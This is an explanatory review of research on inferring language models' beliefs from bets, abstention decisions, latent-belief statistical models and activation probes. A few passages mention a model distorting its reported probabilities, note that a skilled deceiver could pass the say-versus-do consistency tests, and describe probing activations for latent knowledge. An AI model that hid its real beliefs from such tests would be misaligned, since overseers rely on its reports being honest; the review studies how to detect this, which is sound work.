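To infer a probability from an estimate, a researcher has to assume how the model turned one into the other. Bets need less guesswork, because the payoffs determine how likely an event must be for a bet on it to be worthwhile. Suppose a bet wins r dollars if the event happens and loses one dollar if it doesn't. If the event has a probability of p, the expected profit is

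p × r − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). This is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the bet is worth taking. It is 33% for a bet at 2:1, 20% at 4:1 and 10% at 9:1.

A single choice shows only which side of a threshold the probability is on, but a series of choices can place it between two thresholds. A model that bets on a rate cut at 2:1 but refuses at 3:2 has an implied probability between 33% and 40%, the thresholds for those odds. An offer at 7:4, with a threshold of 36%, would narrow the range.

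Ordinary decisions have thresholds too. If failing to test a patient who has kidney disease is twice as bad as testing one who doesn't, testing is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 33%, the same threshold as a 2:1 bet. Smolin and Wilder used this equivalence to write matching prompts about bets and medical errors.

Ramsey (1931) argued in *Truth and probability* that the odds at which a person will bet measure how strongly they believe something. Leonard Savage (1971) connected such bets to proper scoring rules. For example, suppose tickets that pay $1 if an event happens are on sale at every price between $0 and $1, and someone who reports a probability of q buys a tiny share of every ticket that costs less than q. Their total profit is q − q²/2 if the event happens and −q²/2 if it doesn't. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on q, this is minus half the squared gap between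 q and the outcome. Scoring a stated probability with the Brier score is therefore like offering the forecaster a bet at every possible price.

### Choices reveal beliefs and values together

The threshold of 1/(r + 1) applies to an agent that cares only about expected money. People tend to dislike losing a dollar more than they like winning one. If an agent weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, a bet is worth taking only when p × r exceeds λ × (1 − p), so the threshold is λ/(r + λ).

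An agent that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should accept a 2:1 bet only if its probability of winning is above 2/(2 + 2) = 50%. If it thinks a rate cut is 40% likely, it should refuse to bet on one at those odds. But an observer who assumed that it weighed gains and losses equally would wrongly conclude that its probability was below 33%. This is the *identification problem*. A choice depends on both beliefs and values, so different combinations of the two can explain the same choice.

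Smolin and Wilder mention a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a 2:1 bet on it. Loss aversion could explain this only if the model weighted losses more than three times as heavily as gains (λ > 3). *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted λ to the choices of nine models and got values from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2.25 in a classic study of people. With these values, the minimum probability for accepting a 2:1 bet would be between 31% and 44%, so loss aversion alone probably doesn't explain a refusal at 60%.

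One solution is to measure the agent's values first, using events whose probability is not in doubt. Ramsey used a proposition that the person thinks is equally likely to be true or false, and whose truth they don't care about. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) similarly offered ChatGPT and Qwen 50/50 gambles with a fixed gain of $6 and various losses. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, λ is between 6/5 and 6/4, or about 1.35. Its threshold for a 2:1 bet would then be 1.35 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 40%.

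Varying the odds in both directions also works. Suppose a model needs odds of at least 3:1 to bet on a rate cut and at least 4:3 to bet against it. The first switching point gives 3p = λ(1 − p), and the second gives (4/3)(1 − p) = λp. Only p = 0.4 and λ = 2 satisfy both equations. This assumes the model has no other reason to favor one side, such as a reluctance to bet on bad news.

A probability that explains a model's choices in several tasks about the same event is more credible than one inferred from a single bet. The probability of a rate cut, for example, should be the same whether the model is placing a bet, choosing a mortgage or advising a bank, although the gains and losses differ. Some tests of whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions, such as the one in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, don't require knowing the model's values.

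*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that when every option involves a loss, a model that weighs losses heavily makes the same choices as one that is more decisive. A researcher can estimate only the product of loss weighting and decisiveness from these choices, and collecting more of them doesn't separate the two.

Sometimes an action reflects neither beliefs nor values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a simple grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but tried to go that way anyway. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from these moves would conclude that it hadn't noticed the wall.

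### Whether stated payoffs motivate a model

A researcher can specify the payoffs in the prompt, which would solve the identification problem if the model adopted them as its own values. Economists use real money to make payoffs matter to people. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* argues that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation, and hard to justify assuming that it has any particular values.

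In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with announced payoffs. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of c, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 9% for the smallest penalty and 99% for the largest. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. If these choices reflected the models' probabilities, the models would have been nearly certain of almost all their answers.

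Their stated confidence did not fit this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its decisions matched the threshold rule, applied to its stated confidence, on only 19% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule for the model, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

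*I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini responded to some payoffs but not in the right proportions. Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left the error rate among its answers at about 42%. Increasing the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 reduced that rate to about 29%. A right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should have abstained every time with the larger reward, but it still answered some questions.

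The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the payoffs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of small open models. When the stated threshold was 75%, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

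Without the instruction, the models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. No fixed probability can explain both choices. For one of the models, this happened on up to 40% of the questions. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, they barely responded to the threshold, so their difficulty was not just in judging their own knowledge. Varying the odds therefore also tests whether a model's choices imply a probability. If the choices don't change in the right direction as the odds change, there is no threshold from which to infer one.

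Payoffs do affect a model's behavior when they are rewards in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model that could abstain on problems with numerical answers. The model initially got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering would earn a positive reward on average as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was less than 2.34 times the reward for a right one (0.701 ÷ 0.299). After training with a quarter of this penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Its decisions therefore showed almost nothing about which problems it found easier. Training also changes the model whose beliefs the researcher wants to measure.

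### Bets that contradict a model's confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the actions of seven models with their confidence in separate conversations. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first step checked whether the models understood betting. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that gave heads a 25% or 75% chance. Betting everything on the underpriced side yields the most money on average. Betting a third of the money on that side yields the highest average logarithm of money, a measure that gives large losses more weight. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the ideal amount every time. Only Gemma ever chose the wrong side.

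The main test used 366 Metaculus questions that had opened after the models' training data ended. The team measured each model's probability for the event both by asking for it and by using the token probabilities of "true" and "false". In a separate conversation, the model saw a market price and had to bet. It should have bet on "Yes" if its probability was above the price and on "No" if it was below.

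Every model chose the side that its own probability favored in at most 79% of its bets. Several models, including the GPT models, bet against their own probability more often than with it. When the goal was to maximize the average logarithm of wealth, most models bet amounts that were further from the ideal than zero would have been.

The way Pal and colleagues measured confidence probably explains some of the mismatch. A post-trained model whose implicit probability for an event was 30% might put nearly all the token probability on "false", its best guess. It would be right to bet on "Yes" at a price of 20%, but the test would count that bet as a contradiction. Stated probabilities avoid this problem, but the models' bets often contradicted those too.

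Near-ties could also bring the match rate down toward 50%. If a model states 46% and the price is 45%, a trivial change in its estimate reverses the correct bet. But random variation would not push the rate below 50%.

A more serious objection is that the market price gave the models new information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) treats the market price as the consensus of human traders. A model that had estimated 60% might reasonably lower its estimate on seeing a price of 45%, so its bet would reflect a different belief from the one Pal and colleagues had measured. But a partial adjustment doesn't reverse the bet. A model that moved halfway, to 52.5%, should still bet on "Yes", though with a smaller stake. The objection can therefore explain bets of the wrong size more easily than bets on the wrong side.

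If a model fully adopted the market price as its own probability, neither bet would be profitable in expectation, and its choice of side would be arbitrary because the prompt required it to bet. But each model mostly chose the same side under both goals (a correlation of about 0.9), so its choices were not random. They could have come from a stable belief or a habit, such as always betting on the less likely outcome.

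The prompt also told the models that the market was inefficient and that they should form their own estimate first. This should have reduced the influence of the price, but seeing the price could still have changed the models' reasoning. A cleaner test would show the price before asking for the probability too, or tell the model that the odds had been drawn at random. Pal and colleagues did neither, so the models may have treated the price as new information, which could explain part of the mismatch.

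It cannot explain the other two experiments, which involved no market. In one, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. The researchers checked only whether a model searched less often when it was more confident, and did not assume any particular threshold for searching. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if the share of questions answered without searching rises with every step up in confidence. Most correlations were positive but well below 1, and those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were about zero.

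In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend its answers more often when it is more confident in them. The same kind of rank correlation, averaged over four sets of questions, was 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 0.84 for GPT-4o, but only 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Better calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the three experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task performance and consistency. Seven models are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that a model can be well calibrated on a set of questions without acting on its confidence. The results may not hold for current models, since Smolin and Wilder found that framing affected the most capable models of 2026 much less than it affected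 weaker ones.

### Stake size as a confidence signal

The size of a stake can show how confident a model is, while accepting or refusing a bet gives only a yes or no. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In nine of the 18 runs, they also bet an imaginary currency on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and could stake between 1 and 100,000 at a time. Each run had 600 predictions, for a total of 5,400 with betting and 5,400 without.

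| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong. Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it (p = 0.089), so betting did not clearly improve them.

Growth in the models' balances could explain part of the pattern in the table. A run had four rounds of 150 bets, and the stakes in a round could not add up to more than the model's balance. This limited the average stake to about 6,700 coins in the first round. By the last round, the average balance was 4.3 million coins, which raised the limit to about 29,000. Over the same period, the models' accuracy rose from 75% to 87% as they learned which predictions had been right. Larger stakes would have gone with higher accuracy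 even if each model had staked the same amount on every prediction in a round.

The stakes can rank predictions, but they don't translate directly into probabilities. To maximize its expected balance, a model should place the maximum stake on its surest predictions until its money runs out, so a prediction it gives a 90% chance of being right could get the same stake as one at 99%. Todasco also did not ask for probabilities, so the study can't show whether stakes are more informative than stated confidence, and writing down a stake may not be very different from writing down a percentage.

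### Whether confidence causes the decision

A model's confidence may predict its decisions without causing them. For instance, an obscure question could lower the model's confidence and separately make it more cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated whether confidence causes decisions by changing a model's internal activations.

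One study gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. It measured confidence in the first round by the token probability of the chosen option, recalibrated using other questions. For GPT-4o, this confidence predicted abstention in the second round, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. The prompt included an instruction to be cautious but no payoffs. A 77% threshold would be right if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.77 ÷ 0.23 = 3.3 times the reward for a right one.

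Kumaran and colleagues ran the causal test on Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions it had answered confidently and over 25 it had answered with little confidence, then took the difference between the two averages. They added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28% of these questions without any intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

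They estimated that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because their measure of the change in confidence included the probability of the "abstain" option, and the model abstained whenever that option had the highest probability. The measure therefore partly reflected the decision itself. They also chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with the probability of abstaining. The intervention clearly controlled abstention, but it may have done so partly by changing the model's readiness to answer rather than its confidence that the answer was right.

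These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A model's confidence could determine which questions it declines, while the payoffs in the prompt have little effect on how many it declines. A researcher could then use abstentions to identify which answers the model is less sure of, but would need a separate estimate of the model's threshold for declining to infer a probability.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt does not ensure that the model follows it. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given level, and it did abstain more as they raised that level. But when its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. A researcher who assumed that it had followed the instruction exactly would infer a confidence of about 46%. The models in this study had to answer without written reasoning,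 and models that reason first might apply a threshold more accurately.

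## Inferring one belief from many kinds of answer

Inferring a probability from a bet requires an assumption about the model's values, and each other kind of answer requires its own assumption. A researcher can rely less on any one assumption by combining many kinds of answer about the same event. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 20% chance of kidney disease, recommends a test and turns down a bet on the diagnosis. The researcher can look for the probability that best predicts all three answers. This probability is a *latent belief*, which the researcher can't observe directly and estimates from its effects, as an examiner estimates a student's ability from answers to many questions.

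### When a fitted number counts as a belief

A statistical program will find a best-fitting number for any set of answers, even random ones, so finding one doesn't show that the language model believes anything. Philosophers disagree about what would show that it does.

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that people pass this test and apples don't. Daniel Dennett wrote that any system whose behavior we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). On this view, if a latent belief predicts a model's answers well enough, the model has that belief.

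*Representationalists* also require an internal state that represents the world and plays the right part in producing behavior. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria for such a state in a language model. The state should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right, coherent, and similar in form across subjects, and the model should use it to decide what to write. They doubted that researchers could identify stable beliefs from behavior alone, partly because payoffs may not motivate a model. They also thought models' behavior was too limited, since models did not make long-term plans.

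That last point is now out of date. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes coding agents that divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to explain all its behavior with one set of beliefs.

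Suppose a doctor writes down answers to 16 questions about each of 500 patients, and a simple program looks them up. The doctor's estimate of each patient's risk, a single number, would predict the program's answers very well, even though nothing inside the program represents a probability. A representationalist would say the belief is the doctor's. An interpretationist would have to either say that the program has beliefs or argue that 16 fixed questions cover too little behavior to judge by.

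DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Chalmers avoids the dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by crediting models with *quasi-beliefs*, which depend only on how an observer can interpret a system's behavior. Congdon (2025) replies in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. But someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can leave the question open, as Smolin and Wilder do. They test whether a latent belief predicts a model's answers, and accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

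### From one number to sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder call the latent belief z. It is a number between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each case, such as a patient. They assume that z influences every answer about the case, and that the answers have no other connection:

z → answer 1, answer 2, …, answer 16

This is a strong assumption, because z has to account for everything the answers have in common. If a model recommended more tests and accepted more bets for patients with long medical histories, without assigning those patients higher probabilities, z could not explain the pattern.

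The model also needs limits on how z can affect an answer. Otherwise a single number could "predict" anything, since its digits could simply list the 16 answers in code. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own α and β. β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at that point is the fitted decision threshold. The same formula can be written as

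odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of the threshold)^β

Suppose the threshold is 1/3 (odds of 0.5) and β is 4. If z is 0.4, its odds are 0.67, and the odds of "yes" are (0.67 ÷ 0.5)⁴ = 3.2, a probability of 76%. If z is 0.2, the probability of "yes" is only 6%. With β = 1, the two probabilities would be 57% and 33%, so the decision would be much weaker evidence about z.

For the stated probability, they use a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1:

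stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The reports average z, and a higher φ makes them cluster more closely around z. For z = 0.4, their standard deviation is 0.11 if φ is 20 and 0.05 if φ is 100. Questions with five ordered options use a similar formula with four cut-off points.

Once the researcher knows these formulas, they can use one answer to help predict another. Suppose z is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 for a new patient, and the model accepts a bet with a threshold of 1/3 and β = 4. The model has a 76% chance of accepting if z is 0.4 and a 6% chance if z is 0.2, so its acceptance raises the probability that z is 0.4 from 50% to 93%. For another prompt with the same threshold and β, the predicted chance of "yes" is then 0.93 × 76% + 0.07 × 6% = 71%.

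Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case. These are the ones about kidney disease.

| Kind of answer | Prompts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | State the probability of disease |
| Verbal scale | 1 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | Choose one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
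| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points and loses 1 |
| Unequal costs | 4 | Decide on screening when a missed case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as needless screening |

The last three rows match because a 5% threshold, a 19:1 bet and a cost ratio of 19 all lead to the same choice. Seven of the 16 prompts mention a probability or ask how likely something is. The other nine only name the event and ask for a decision that depends on it.

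Each of the three domains had 500 cases. In the first, the cases were patients from an American health survey. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player could see and judged another player. In the third, the model read descriptions of two versions of a survey experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average response. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6.

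### Predicting the other answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas for each model and domain on 80% of the cases, and used some of those cases to decide when to stop fitting. On the remaining cases, they estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. In one test they predicted the 13 decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and in another they did the reverse.

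They scored the predictions with the *concordance index*, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions shifted gradually from no to yes as z rose, while those of more capable models switched over a narrow range of z.

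Using two numbers per case for z instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did using more flexible curves.

A harder test is to predict a kind of decision that the fitting never included. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the prompts with a threshold, and put the threshold that each prompt implies, τ, into the formula:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

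With this formula, someone who has seen a model follow stated thresholds and weigh unequal costs can predict its bets without having seen it bet. For the most capable models, the AUROC was close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, whether the framing, the domain, or both were new. For weaker models, these predictions were much worse than those fitted to the specific prompt and domain.

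These results are good evidence that the answers of strong models share a common basis. They don't show that the basis is accurate, since a rule that scored patients by age alone could produce equally predictable answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model may have written down a probability before making many of its decisions. If so, part of the agreement came from the model stating much the same number each time, and the results are weaker evidence about decisions made without such reasoning.

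Smolin and Wilder also checked how much of z they could recover from the numerical probability alone. They predicted each of the other 15 answers twice, once from that probability and once from all the answers except the one they were predicting. For the best models, predictions from the probability alone achieved over 90% of the performance of predictions from all the remaining answers. For weak models the proportion was much lower. Performance here means concordance above the chance level of 0.5, so if all the remaining answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the probability alone gave 0.87, the proportion would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40 = 92.5%.

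This is a strong argument for asking a capable model directly for its probability when the aim is to predict its decisions. It doesn't show that the probability is a good forecast of the event.

### A scale taken from the stated probability

The 90% figure measures concordance, which depends only on the order of the predictions, so it also can't show whether the stated probability is the right size. The value of z can't provide an independent check either, because the beta formula makes it equal to the average stated probability. Smolin and Wilder chose this *anchor* to put z on a probability scale.

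Suppose a model acts on a probability of 33% but halves the odds whenever someone asks for a number, so it states 20%. The fit will put z at 20%. The model still accepts a 2:1 bet once the probability it acts on reaches 33%, so the fitted decision threshold for that bet will be 20%. The predictions will be just as accurate as if the model had reported honestly, because a different α fully compensates for the distortion. An observer could conclude either that the model understates its beliefs or that it is too ready to bet. Adding more kinds of answer therefore doesn't by itself remove the identification problem.

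Comparing a model's fitted thresholds with the instructed ones is a partial check for distortion in its reports. If a model halved the odds in its reports but otherwise followed instructions, its fitted thresholds would be about 20%, 11%, 5% and 3% instead of the instructed 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Smolin and Wilder plotted the fitted thresholds for three of the models, and those of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were close to the instructed ones, so its reports and decisions seem to use roughly the same scale. The check would miss a distortion that also affected the number the model compared with the threshold.

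In the version with two latent numbers, the stated probability depended only on the first number, while decisions could depend on both. If the models' decisions had relied heavily on a second belief that their stated probabilities did not reflect, the second number should have improved the predictions.

Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under the other two framings. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. For example, a weak model might treat one patient as a higher risk than another in every task without representing either risk as a particular percentage.

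### Whether actions reveal more than the report

Smolin and Wilder's method depends on particular formulas. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which Wilder co-wrote, makes weaker assumptions. It covers any agent that tends to choose the actions it values more, possibly with some randomness, and doesn't assume what the agent values. If such an agent's reported probability is the belief behind its choices, the data must satisfy two conditions.

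The first is *conditional independence*. Among cases with the same report, the action should provide no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | report, action) = P(outcome | report)

Suppose a model reports a 30% risk of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 30% of each group turn out to have it, the model passes the test. If 48% of the first group and 18% of the second have it, the overall rate is still 30%, but the model has distinguished between patients to whom it gave the same risk, evidently using information that the reported risk left out.

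The model can pass even if its reports aren't calibrated. If 20% of both groups had the disease, for example, it would pass although its reports were too high. Loss aversion doesn't affect the result either, because it could change how many of the 100 patients the model diagnoses but wouldn't help it pick out the sick ones among patients it considers equally at risk.

The second condition is *monotonicity*: choices should move steadily with the reported risk. With two actions, a higher reported risk should never make a diagnosis less likely. With three, the researcher has to assign each action a value for how much better it is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Suppose the values are 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. If a model diagnoses 10% of its lowest-risk patients and defers on 50%, their average value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5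 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it diagnoses 30% of the next group and defers on 40%, the average rises to 0.50, as it should. The study sorted patients into five groups by reported risk and searched for the values that made the smallest rise between neighboring groups as large as possible. This test is lenient because a model fails only if no set of values fits its behavior.

The researchers proved that these two conditions are all that such data can test. If a model's answers satisfy both, some roughly rational agent that really held the reported beliefs could have given the same answers. Passing therefore shows only that the answers are consistent with the reported beliefs, and a skilled deceiver could also pass.

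The experiments covered four medical tasks. Two used real records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used simulated children with fever or persistent crying, generated from probability models that a pediatric expert had built. For each of 200 patients per task, the researchers asked the language model five times for a probability and, in a separate conversation, whether it could make a diagnosis and, if so, what. They then predicted the patients' true condition from the reported probability, with and without the language model's action, and measured how much the action reduced the squared error.

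| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the action | Tasks in which choices clearly moved with the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

In a separate statistical test, actions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the reduction in error was clearly above zero in only eight. The reduction averaged 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Llama's choices on the fever task were the only ones that clearly moved in the wrong direction.

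Some of this extra information may come from ordinary noise in the reports. The same model's probabilities for the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across repetitions. Suppose a model believes one patient's risk is 20% and another's is 60%, but happens to report 40% for both. If it later diagnoses only the second patient, its decisions will reveal a difference that was absent from its reports, even though it concealed nothing. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model allows for this by treating each report as a noisy measurement of z.

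A model could also fail the test because its values depend on the patient. It might diagnose older people more readily because it treats a missed illness as worse for them. Since older people are sick more often, its diagnoses would carry information about the outcome. The study deliberately counts such a preference as part of the model's belief. If values could vary freely from patient to patient, they could explain any set of choices, and no test would be possible.

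Recalibrating the reports did not solve the problem, because it cannot separate patients who received the same number. The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers by about as much as repeating the question did, and Llama's by more than twice that.

### The random reporter

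A model can satisfy conditional independence without having any beliefs about the patients it diagnoses. Suppose it diagnoses each patient by tossing a coin and reports a random probability. Among the patients given a probability of 70%, those it diagnoses as sick are no more likely to be sick than the others, because neither the probability nor the diagnosis depends on the patient. The model passes the first test because that test detects information a model used but left out of its report, and this model used no information about the patients.

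The monotonicity condition rules out the random reporter only if it requires the chance of a diagnosis to rise clearly with the reported probability. The random reporter has a 50% chance of diagnosing a patient whatever it reports, so it passes a weaker version that only requires the chance not to fall. In the real results, the choices were compatible with no rise at all in six of the 16 combinations. One of these was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, where knowing the action reduced the error by 0.00%. A model that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would also get this apparently perfect score, so the score is not evidence that GPT-5's reports guided its decisions.

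Repeating the question would be enough to identify the random reporter, because its probability for the same patient would keep changing. The random reporter would also fail Smolin and Wilder's main test, because none of its answers would help predict the others.

Smolin and Wilder applied the conditional-independence test to z itself. Once z was known, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the outcome, on average less than 5% on a scale relative to how common the outcome was. This test is easier to pass than the one in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, because Smolin and Wilder estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision.

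### Whose belief the number measures

A company can run the same language model in thousands of conversations at once, so it isn't obvious what the believer is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists several candidates: the model itself, meaning its trained parameters; the hardware running it; and a *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The paper adds two more based on the persona the model adopts. Chalmers favors a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar answer to the problem of instability, in which each conversation produces a separate agent. A model that wants to write poetry in one conversation and win at chess in another would then not be inconsistent.

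Whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single instance of it affects what a researcher should measure. Answers from different conversations are repeated measurements of one belief if the model holds it, but measurements of different beliefs if each instance holds its own. In the second case, the answers can disagree even if each accurately reflects what its instance believes.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's reasoning affects the probability it reports. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely the event was in each of 30 cases per domain, without telling them to settle on a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability in five separate copies of each conversation, which gave 25 reports per case. If the reasoning didn't matter, reports that followed the same piece would be no more alike than reports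 that followed different ones.

In fact, about half the variance in the reports on a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. If the 25 reports had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, about 7 points would come from differences between the pieces of reasoning and another 7 from variation after the same piece. (Variances add up, but standard deviations don't.)

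Smolin and Wilder also collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case, and again used probability reports to predict decisions and decisions to predict probability reports. Predictions were generally better, sometimes by a lot, when both kinds of answer followed the same reasoning, but they were still better than chance when the reasoning was different. The model's parameters therefore produce a general tendency in how it judges a case, and the reasoning in a particular conversation shifts that judgement.

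Part of the effect could be repetition. The models were asked how likely the event was, so the reasoning may often have ended with a phrase such as "fairly unlikely", which the later answers could follow. The experiment also included only two models, neither among the strongest in the study.

These results offer another explanation for some mismatches between what models say and do. Pal and colleagues compared confidence and bets from separate conversations, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also took its probabilities and diagnoses from separate ones. A model that reasons afresh in each conversation may act on a different belief from the one it reported. Averaging many reports would better estimate the model's general tendency. But to learn what an agent believed when it deleted a file, an investigator would do better to copy the conversation up to that point, including the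 agent's reasoning, and ask the question there.

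## Reading probabilities from internal activations

The methods described so far work from what a model writes or from its token probabilities. A researcher with a copy of the model can also examine its *activations*, the thousands of numbers that the network computes at each of its layers for each token. A *probe* is a small model trained to estimate something from these numbers, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

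probability = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 1.2, and b = 0.6, the total is 0.4 and the probability is 60%.

The probe's training determines what the 60% is a probability of. A researcher can train a probe to give an event and its complement probabilities that add up to 1, which is the internal counterpart of a coherence check. A probe trained to predict the answers a model gives when asked repeatedly estimates how often each answer occurs, without sampling them. A probe trained on data showing which of the model's answers were right estimates answer confidence. The counterpart for decisions is Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, which changed how often a model abstained by changing its activations. All of these methods require access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use them only on open models.

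### Consistency inside the network

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for the answers to yes-or-no questions in a model's activations without using any correct answers. The researcher gives the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". Subtracting the average activations of each group removes most of the difference between the two words themselves. The researcher then trains a probe to minimize

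[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's probabilities that each version is true. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the prompt began with other questions that had been answered wrongly, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall.

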